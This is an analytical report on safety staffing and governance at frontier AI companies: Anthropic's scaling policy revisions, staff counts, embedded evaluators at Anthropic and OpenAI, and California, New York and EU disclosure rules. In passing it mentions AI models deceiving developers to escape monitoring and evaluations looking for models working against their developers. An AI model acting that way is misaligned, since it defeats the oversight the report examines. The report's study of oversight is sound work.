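*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the first policy also committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer had to make sure the company carried out the policy and report to the board every quarter. The officer was the obvious person to name in Anthropic's answer to the UK government about scaling up its models, but Anthropic didn't mention the post, so officials would have had to look it up in the policy.

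Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Choosing a co-founder gave the post influence, because colleagues would find him hard to ignore. But each man also had a senior technical job, so he was judging the work of a company he helped to run. Microsoft had a similar arrangement with Kevin Scott, though there is no comparable recording of an Anthropic officer pressing for fast releases.

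By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the officer's role also included deciding, with the chief executive, whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Before releasing a model, the two had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies could object, but the release didn't require their approval.

The officer was also responsible for ensuring the policy had sufficient resources. Meta later gave its Chief AI Officer a similar duty, but neither company said how many people would be sufficient.

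The officer counts as one member of the safety staff, but he has another demanding job, and it is unclear how much of his week he spends on the role. In 2024 Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the daily work, according to the news site AI Productivity. The company presumably thought the officer couldn't do all of it himself.

### Reporting breaches

Under version 2.2, employees could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. On 24 March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation, which it had given its staff in February. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route is probably useful, since an employee who isn't sure may not want to accuse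 a colleague.

However, these channels are for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so their value depends on what the policy requires. An employee who thought Anthropic was training a model without adequate safeguards could point to the promise to pause before February 2026, but afterwards might have no breach to report, even if they strongly disagreed with the company.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had broken its own procedures during the policy's first year. It said it had finished evaluations three days late, been unclear about documentation, and missed ways to improve its standard tests. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk to safety and used them to argue for more flexibility in the new version.

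A three-day delay is minor. The weaknesses in testing could matter more, because testers who don't get the best performance out of a model may underestimate what it can do. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering any of this, so Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. The disclosure is fairly good evidence that someone at the company was checking compliance, but it doesn't show that they could have stopped a release.

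### The February 2026 revision

The table compares the main versions.

| Version | In force from | Commitment on pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safety procedures fall behind |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Don't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause |
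| 3.1 | Later in 2026 | No unilateral commitment, but Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. It also provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports with external review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. In a post about the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot about the old policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

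The risk reports may well give outsiders more information than they had before, but they don't replace the promise to pause. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any other company can. Outsiders could have caught Anthropic breaking a promise to pause, but when pausing is optional, they can't show that it broke a rule by not pausing.

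The revision also weakened the position of anyone inside the company who wanted a pause. The officer could previously tell the chief executive that Anthropic had publicly committed to one, but would now have to persuade him that it was wise. Google's reviewers could no longer make a similar argument after the company removed the list of applications it would not pursue.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A citation therefore needs the version number as well as the year.

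### The board and the trust

Anthropic gives its most detailed account of who controls the company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

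The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes in most other shareholder votes, including the election of the remaining directors. The co-founders include McCandlish and Kaplan, the two people who have served as Responsible Scaling Officer.

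Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It can replace directors who neglect safety, which is a considerable power, but that is different from reviewing a model before release. A model might be on sale for months before the trustees had replaced enough of the board to change a decision.

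The requirement to balance interests is also loose. Experts told the Associated Press that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit became costly.

### Staff numbers

Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported that the securities filing lists about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, compared with roughly 940 at the end of 2024. These totals include salespeople and accountants as well as safety researchers.

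Without a separate figure for safety, the growth in headcount doesn't show how safety staffing changed. If, for example, 100 of the 940 employees at the end of 2024 worked on safety, or about 11%, Anthropic would have needed about 560 safety staff by September 2026 to keep the same share. If it had 200, it could truthfully say that it had doubled its safety staff, even though their share had fallen to less than 4%.

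Any such figure would also depend on whether it covered only work on catastrophic risk. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic treated that work as separate from its other safety work, which included reducing bias and misinformation, protecting privacy and studying AI's effects on society.

### Why a filing to investors carries more legal risk

If Anthropic put a false safety headcount in a voluntary report, the FTC or a state could take action. If the false headcount were in a registration statement, people who bought the shares could also sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 applies if the statement, when it took effect, was materially false or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they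 have a defence if they investigated properly, which gives them good reason to ask where a number came from before it goes into the filing.

The figure would still have to be material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Materiality is easier to argue for Anthropic than for most companies, because it could lose customers and face lawsuits after a serious accident. If it claimed 500 safety researchers and had 50, investors could argue that they had bought shares in a riskier business than it had described.

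Once a company's shares are trading, investors can also sue over misleading statements in a voluntary safety report, but they usually have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

The stricter rules don't guarantee that every sentence in a filing is reliable. The SEC doesn't vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, as the cover page of Anthropic's states. Broad statements of values are also hard to enforce. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the Associated Press noted that the words were not legally binding.

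### The Coxon resignation and the November statement

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, as the company prepared to sell shares. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The State of AI, a news site, reported that Coxon expected people to doubt his motives and wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril".

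Coxon's complaint is about what the companies are building and how responsibly they are doing it, and would apply even if Anthropic had doubled its safety staff that year. Jan Leike, by contrast, said his own team at OpenAI had struggled to get the computing power it needed, which was evidence about the influence of safety staff. Coxon's departure is weaker evidence on that question, though it shows that at least one researcher thought he could do more good outside the company.

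The same newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon may have agreed about much of the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at a company that builds the technology.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Their main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

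The charge has some support in Anthropic's own filing. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that self-improving AI was the core of the business plan, and wrote that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. This too is an objection to the company's strategy. Even a large safety team that could delay individual releases might have no say over the plan to build self-improving AI.

The organisers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause commitment. This involves both kinds of complaint, because the decision was a strategic choice by Anthropic's leaders and also removed a rule that safety staff could have used against them.

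Anthropic had already given much of its answer before the statement came out. It had said in version 3.1 of its policy that it could still pause, and according to Mowshowitz, it took the position in the filing that slowing down would work only if the whole industry did it. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might overtake it. That is a serious argument, but every other leading company can make it too, and it does little to help Anthropic's safety staff in a dispute about whether to stop.

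## Independent evidence on how many safety staff there are and how much authority they have

Anthropic's securities filing gives its total staff but apparently no figure for safety staff, so outsiders have had to make their own counts. Counts for the same company can differ more than tenfold, mostly because people define safety work differently. Evidence about authority is scarcer and comes mainly from interviews and, since autumn 2026, from outside evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give internal access.

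### Counting safety researchers

The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical AI safety. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. The totals cover the whole field, including nonprofits and universities as well as AI companies.

The post's author listed the organisations, estimated the safety staff at each and added up the estimates. The table shows 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. When a reader said the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic looked surprisingly small, the author replied that they came partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. They covered only teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The author conceded that the figures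 might be too low because the companies had been growing quickly.

This method leaves out people who don't publish, so it would probably miss someone who tests chatbots before launch or decides whether to ban a customer. It also makes the field look small compared with the companies' own totals. Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the post found 600 technical staff worldwide a year later.

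Two earlier figures help check the table. Google DeepMind's researchers put their own number at between 30 and 50 in August 2024 and were hiring again six months later, so the table's 30 is probably too low for 2025. The table's 15 for OpenAI is close to the 16 that Daniel Kokotajlo thought were left there in August 2024. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though both numbers are rough and leave out most work on current products.

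For non-technical organisations, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* often relies on guesses about what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety, and some of these may have been too high, according to a reply to a reader. Other errors went the opposite way. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, called the center's figure a major undercount and suggested 18. In the 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, an edit raised the figures for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each. Some of these errors may cancel out in a total for the field, but they don't in a figure for one company. It is safest to assume that any single company's figure could be wrong by a factor of two, even if everyone agrees on the definition of safety staff.

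A larger count may appear soon. The blog post *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes a spring 2026 project, commissioned by MATS Research, to find every organisation working on AI safety and estimate its headcount and spending. MATS had not published the results when the post appeared. The contractor who gathered the data worked almost entirely from public information and kept running into the same problems. One person held senior positions at four organisations and could easily be counted four times. Contractors were hard to include, and the one gathering the data noted not being counted anywhere.

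The post says that Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams". Safety staff are harder to count at Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, which has an estimated 50 employees and has published almost nothing. Its name suggests that all 50 work on safety, but a count based on publications would include none of them.

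### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that by her own rough estimate, the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%). The 373 included roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

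Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could mean alignment research, red-teaming, policy, or trust and safety. The figure for OpenAI is about 13 times the 15 listed in the forum post's table a few months earlier. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff in between, but the two counts much more likely cover different jobs.

The table starts with Olson's figures and shows how much the share changes under different assumptions. The narrow count replaces OpenAI's 200 with 15. The broad count adds Google DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people, assuming Olson left it out.

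| Assumption | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson's figures | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Larger workforce | 373 | 12,000 | 3.1% |
| Narrow count at OpenAI | 188 | 11,000 | 1.7% |
| Narrow count and larger workforce | 188 | 12,000 | 1.6% |
| Broad count at Google DeepMind | 463 | 11,000 | 4.2% |

A fair summary of the share of staff working on safety would be 3.4%, with a range of about 1.6% to 4.2%. Changing the definition of safety at one company halves the result, while adding 1,000 people to the workforce makes little difference. The range may be too narrow, because it doesn't vary the figure for Anthropic and uses counts from different months. Olson may also have already included the Google DeepMind team.

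The Center for AI Policy's 4% figure for Microsoft is a share of AI employees, so it isn't comparable with similar percentages of all staff.

An average also hides the differences between companies. If OpenAI has 200 safety staff and xAI has three, readers can learn almost nothing about xAI from their combined share. But the finding that xAI has very few safety staff is more reliable than the 3.4%, because the MATS contractor reached much the same conclusion from public information, and no reasonable definition of safety staff would raise the count from three to a large number.

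### What responsible AI staff told researchers

Headcounts don't show whether companies listen to their safety staff. The best-known academic evidence on this comes from two interview studies, both several years old.

Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents. The researchers prepared their main questions but could follow up on the answers. They asked what responsible AI work was like at the time and what would have to change for it to go well.

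Many interviewees described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Nobody in particular was accountable for responsible AI, and companies often judged employees by measures that rewarded something else. A product manager who delayed a launch to fix a bias problem could miss a target and get no credit for the fix. Interviewees hoped for support built into the organisation, including shared ways of measuring the problem and leaders who would act before a scandal.

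In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. They found that companies' stated policies often had little connection with what happened in practice. Companies prioritised product launches and relied on metrics, but harm was difficult to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the workers relied on, so someone who had spent a year winning over a product team might have to start again with new people. Raising a problem carried a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

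The researchers called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because, like founders, they had to build support for their own work. Blake Lemoine had described much the same position at Google.

Neither study can show how common these problems were, because the samples are small and people frustrated with their jobs may be more willing to give an interview. The participants also worked mostly on fairness and ethics in products rather than on severe risks from frontier models, and the researchers finished before Meta and Google broke up their central teams.

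Later events support some of the findings. David Robinson made the same complaint about launches when he left OpenAI in October 2026. Employees' worries about Google's plan to move its AI responsibility team resemble what Ali and colleagues found about reorganisations. However, this support comes from one resignation essay and one set of leaked worries rather than a new sample.

The earlier description of safety staff as relying only on persuasion needs revising. Since the first study, Google has made reviews compulsory for generative AI, and Anthropic and Meta have given named senior posts a formal role in release decisions. Safety researchers at these companies can now point to a procedure. New interviews, ideally with product managers as well as safety staff, are needed to find out whether this changes many decisions.

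### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, using public evidence and a survey that the companies fill in themselves. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) reproduces some of the answers. Asked whether it had commissioned outside tests of a model before release, and from whom, OpenAI answered that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

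The answer names the outside testers but doesn't include the number of OpenAI employees who handled their findings. A company could commission five outside tests but have only two employees to read the results.

Another indicator rates whether companies have carried out their safety frameworks. In an edition covering eight companies, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and xAI the best rating, "substantially implemented", based on the companies' own survey responses. It found it unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented their frameworks.

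If xAI has two or three safety staff, as reported, the rating is hard to accept as it stands. A very small team could perhaps carry out a short framework, and engineers who aren't counted as safety staff may do some of the work. But the rating can't show whether either is true, because it relies on xAI's own account. Companies also get credit for answering, and Google DeepMind and Meta may have done just as much as xAI but told the Institute less.

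### METR's access at Anthropic

An evaluator inside the company doesn't have to rely on a survey. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators lasting "employee-like access". Their role would include checking whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

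The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026) reports that METR's team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

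Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had researchers working at Anthropic whose combined time came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They looked at data on headcount, computing power and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw employee survey results.

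METR was studying whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not how many people worked on safety, but it could use the same records to check a staffing claim. If Anthropic announced that it had 500 safety researchers, METR could compare that number with the staff list and ask some of them how they spent their week. To test authority, it could look for cases in which safety staff had asked for a delay and find out what happened next.

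Publishing the answer might be harder. For the research study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

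The total number of safety staff doesn't obviously fall under any of the narrower categories Anthropic gave as examples, though a breakdown by project might if it revealed how the company builds its models.

Gyges argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to be a real check. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each of the six METR researchers.

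METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is some evidence against Gyges's view that METR isn't independent. It doesn't answer the point about power, since Anthropic can still disagree and carry on.

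### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September 2026. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

The access is considerably narrower than Altman's phrase suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce staff, subject to OpenAI's approval, have six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

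None of the four projects is about staffing. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work against their developers, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An assessor might still learn something about how much influence safety staff have. METR will see monitoring records from the training run, which could show that a system flagged bad behaviour. But METR would probably have to ask people whether a safety researcher then asked for a pause, and who refused.

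Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The pilot's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are strictest about information from conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

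Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that a manager overruled her objection to a launch. If Apollo finds an email that proves this, it can report the finding, subject to redaction. If her account is the only evidence, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but not what the researcher said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

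If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

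Even employees on the list may hold back, because they can't be sure how frankly they can safely speak after the disputed dismissals in October. Tomek Korbak links one of those dismissals to his contact with METR.

OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be cut from Transluce's report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore learn about a problem that the public can't see, which is useful if its members are prepared to act on it.

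Mowshowitz thought the four organisations were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but he concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's promise. Cotra (2026) raised a more basic problem in September, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify or disprove. Many claims about risk are hard to make precise because the science is so young, but a staff count is much easier to state precisely, and an assessor with the staff list could check it in a few days.

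## What laws and reporting schemes require companies to say about safety staff

Four prominent schemes, from the European Union, California, New York and the G7, don't require companies to publish a safety headcount, so assessors may have no figure to check. The schemes mostly require companies to describe roles and procedures. Companies that join the European scheme must also give the people in those roles adequate resources.

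### Duties that concern people

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may instead do so by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the full text. The code's commitments about staff cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

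Under Commitment 8, a company must define who is responsible for managing systemic risks "across all levels of the organisation". Its management must also oversee whether those people are given resources "appropriate for the systemic risks", including staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lacked computing power.

The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and sets no minimum staffing level. A company with three safety staff could call that number appropriate. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, would then have to show that the risks of the company's models required more staff.

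The Code is more specific about independence. The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development, and a board committee or independent council should oversee the whole process. A company that follows this model and arranges internal assurance is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. A company that chooses another arrangement would have to justify it.

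California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, and the requirement closest to staffing is that it describe how they approach "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

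For each new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that includes the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. They don't have to say how many employees worked on the assessments.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of California's requirements. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same wording for the duty on internal governance, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York could use the stricter wording to reject a framework that mentions a safety council without explaining what the council decides.

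Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The statement lists the company's addresses, its major owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. It has no entry for the size or leadership of the safety team.

The fourth scheme is a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched in February 2025. Companies use it to show how they follow the code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process, and the OECD publishes their answers. The governance questions cover how a company has built risk management into its organisation and whether it trains the relevant staff, but not how many people do the work. A company could answer the training question with a figure like Microsoft's 99% course completion rate.

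| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Hiroshima Process questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that sign | Mainly large frontier developers | Mainly large frontier developers | Volunteers |
| Who receives the reports | AI Office | The public; some risk summaries go to a state office | The public; some risk summaries and the disclosure statement go to a state office | OECD |
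| Public | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Yes |
| Staff numbers | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not requested |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading information supplied to regulators | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the scheme |
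| Status in late 2026 | Commission enforcement scheduled from 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Running since February 2025 |

The penalty in the first column comes from the AI Act, since the Code itself is voluntary.

### When a false staffing claim would break the law

SB 53 bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a headcount in a blog post or a voluntary yearly report if the headcount concerned work on managing catastrophic risk.

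If a company claimed to have 500 researchers working on catastrophic risk but had 50, California would have a fairly strong case against it and wouldn't need to show that any consumer relied on the claim. The state would have a much weaker case against a company that exaggerated the size of its responsible AI staff, because most of those people may work on fairness or privacy.

A true number could also be misleading. If a company announced 22% growth in its catastrophic risk staff without mentioning that it had just dissolved the central team and recruited part-time champions, the state could argue that the announcement gave a false impression overall. The company's best defence would be the exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The law doesn't define safety headcount, so many ways of counting could qualify as reasonable.

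The fines are small for the companies involved. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and the EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 15 times as high. Only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million fine.

Large developers in California must also comply with their own frameworks, which gives some voluntary promises legal force. In its 2026 framework, for example, Meta made its Chief AI Officer responsible for giving the Director of Alignment and Risk enough people, money and computing power. SB 53 probably covers that document. If so, leaving the director without staff would violate the law, though it would be hard to prove that a small team was inadequate.

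When a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. A company whose framework describes a central safety team might therefore have to explain publicly why it closed the team, while one whose framework refers only to "relevant experts" could close the same team without revising its framework. This gives companies a reason to describe their staff vaguely, and New York's requirement for detail only partly counteracts it.

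### California's definition of safety staff

SB 53 contains a definition that could be the basis for a headcount of safety staff. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

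This definition covers a much narrower group than Microsoft's responsible AI community. Someone testing whether a model can help make a pathogen would count, but a researcher studying bias in hiring software probably wouldn't. Contractors might not count either, because the definition refers to employees. It also doesn't specify working hours, so an engineer who spends one day a month on these risks could be counted alongside a full-time researcher.

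The law requires companies to tell all covered employees about their rights. They can post a notice in every workplace, with equivalent arrangements for remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and collect an acknowledgement. A company that chooses the second method has to know who its covered employees are, so it could count them with little extra work, but the law doesn't require it to report the number.

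A covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the public faces a specific and substantial danger can report it even if the company hasn't broken any of its own rules. This partly makes up for Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

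The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Even if the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were covered employees, this part of the law might not have protected them for sharing information with an evaluator. The EU Code gives not retaliating against staff as one example of a healthy risk culture, but that example also concerns information given to authorities.

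New York's final RAISE Act leaves out whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Enforcement so far

California has begun investigating AI companies. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in and said the state was also monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California laws. The title page of the state's main case, the November lawsuit against OpenAI, cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so it is unclear whether a court will soon decide how SB 53's newer ban on misleading statements works.

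New York's law is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In September 2026, she announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that registration opened on 10 November, and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later and was still recruiting for it.

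These offices will have few people to read long frameworks from some of the world's richest companies. They could check a number in a standard form much more easily than a general description of a company's governance.

### What companies disclose under the new rules

Companies' frameworks, like the laws, largely describe responsibilities rather than staff numbers. Anthropic and Meta each made an executive responsible for providing enough resources, but neither said how many people that would take. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly with the Californian and European rules in mind, also describes procedures more than staff.

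Anthropic chose its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. That is hard to reconcile with the EU Code's model arrangement, under which the executive who monitors risk can't also be in charge of research. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, so it would need a different executive to monitor risk or a good explanation of why its own structure works. Meta refused to sign, so the Code's rule separating these roles doesn't apply to it, but the AI Act still does.

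In 2024, Microsoft voluntarily published staff figures that none of the four schemes would have required. But it didn't identify anyone who could refuse a release, whereas Meta's framework names the executives who approve a frontier model.

Microsoft later stopped publishing its total, and Meta stopped publishing its count of privacy staff. Without a legal requirement, a company can stop publishing a voluntary figure whenever it becomes inconvenient or hard to calculate.

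### Should staff numbers be compulsory?

The best reason to require companies to report safety staff numbers is that outsiders would learn about cuts sooner. In 2024 the public found out that OpenAI might have lost nearly half its long-term safety researchers because a former employee made an estimate from memory and contacts. A figure published every six months would have been more reliable, and it would have protected OpenAI if the estimate was wrong.

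Common definitions of safety staff would make companies easier to compare. Two recent counts of OpenAI's safety staff, 15 and roughly 200, probably cover different groups. OpenAI could explain the difference by publishing both figures with definitions.

Regulators may also find it difficult to get staffing figures after an accident. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute that, but a figure filed routinely before an accident would be less contentious than one a regulator demands afterwards.

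Companies could inflate their reported safety staffing by relabeling jobs. A company with 100 safety staff could add "safety" to the titles of 50 product engineers and report 50% growth without doing any more safety work. This is a serious problem, particularly if customers or investors start rewarding high numbers. Penalties for misleading statements would help, as would audits that compare job titles with what people do. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes a law under which such checks might eventually become routine.

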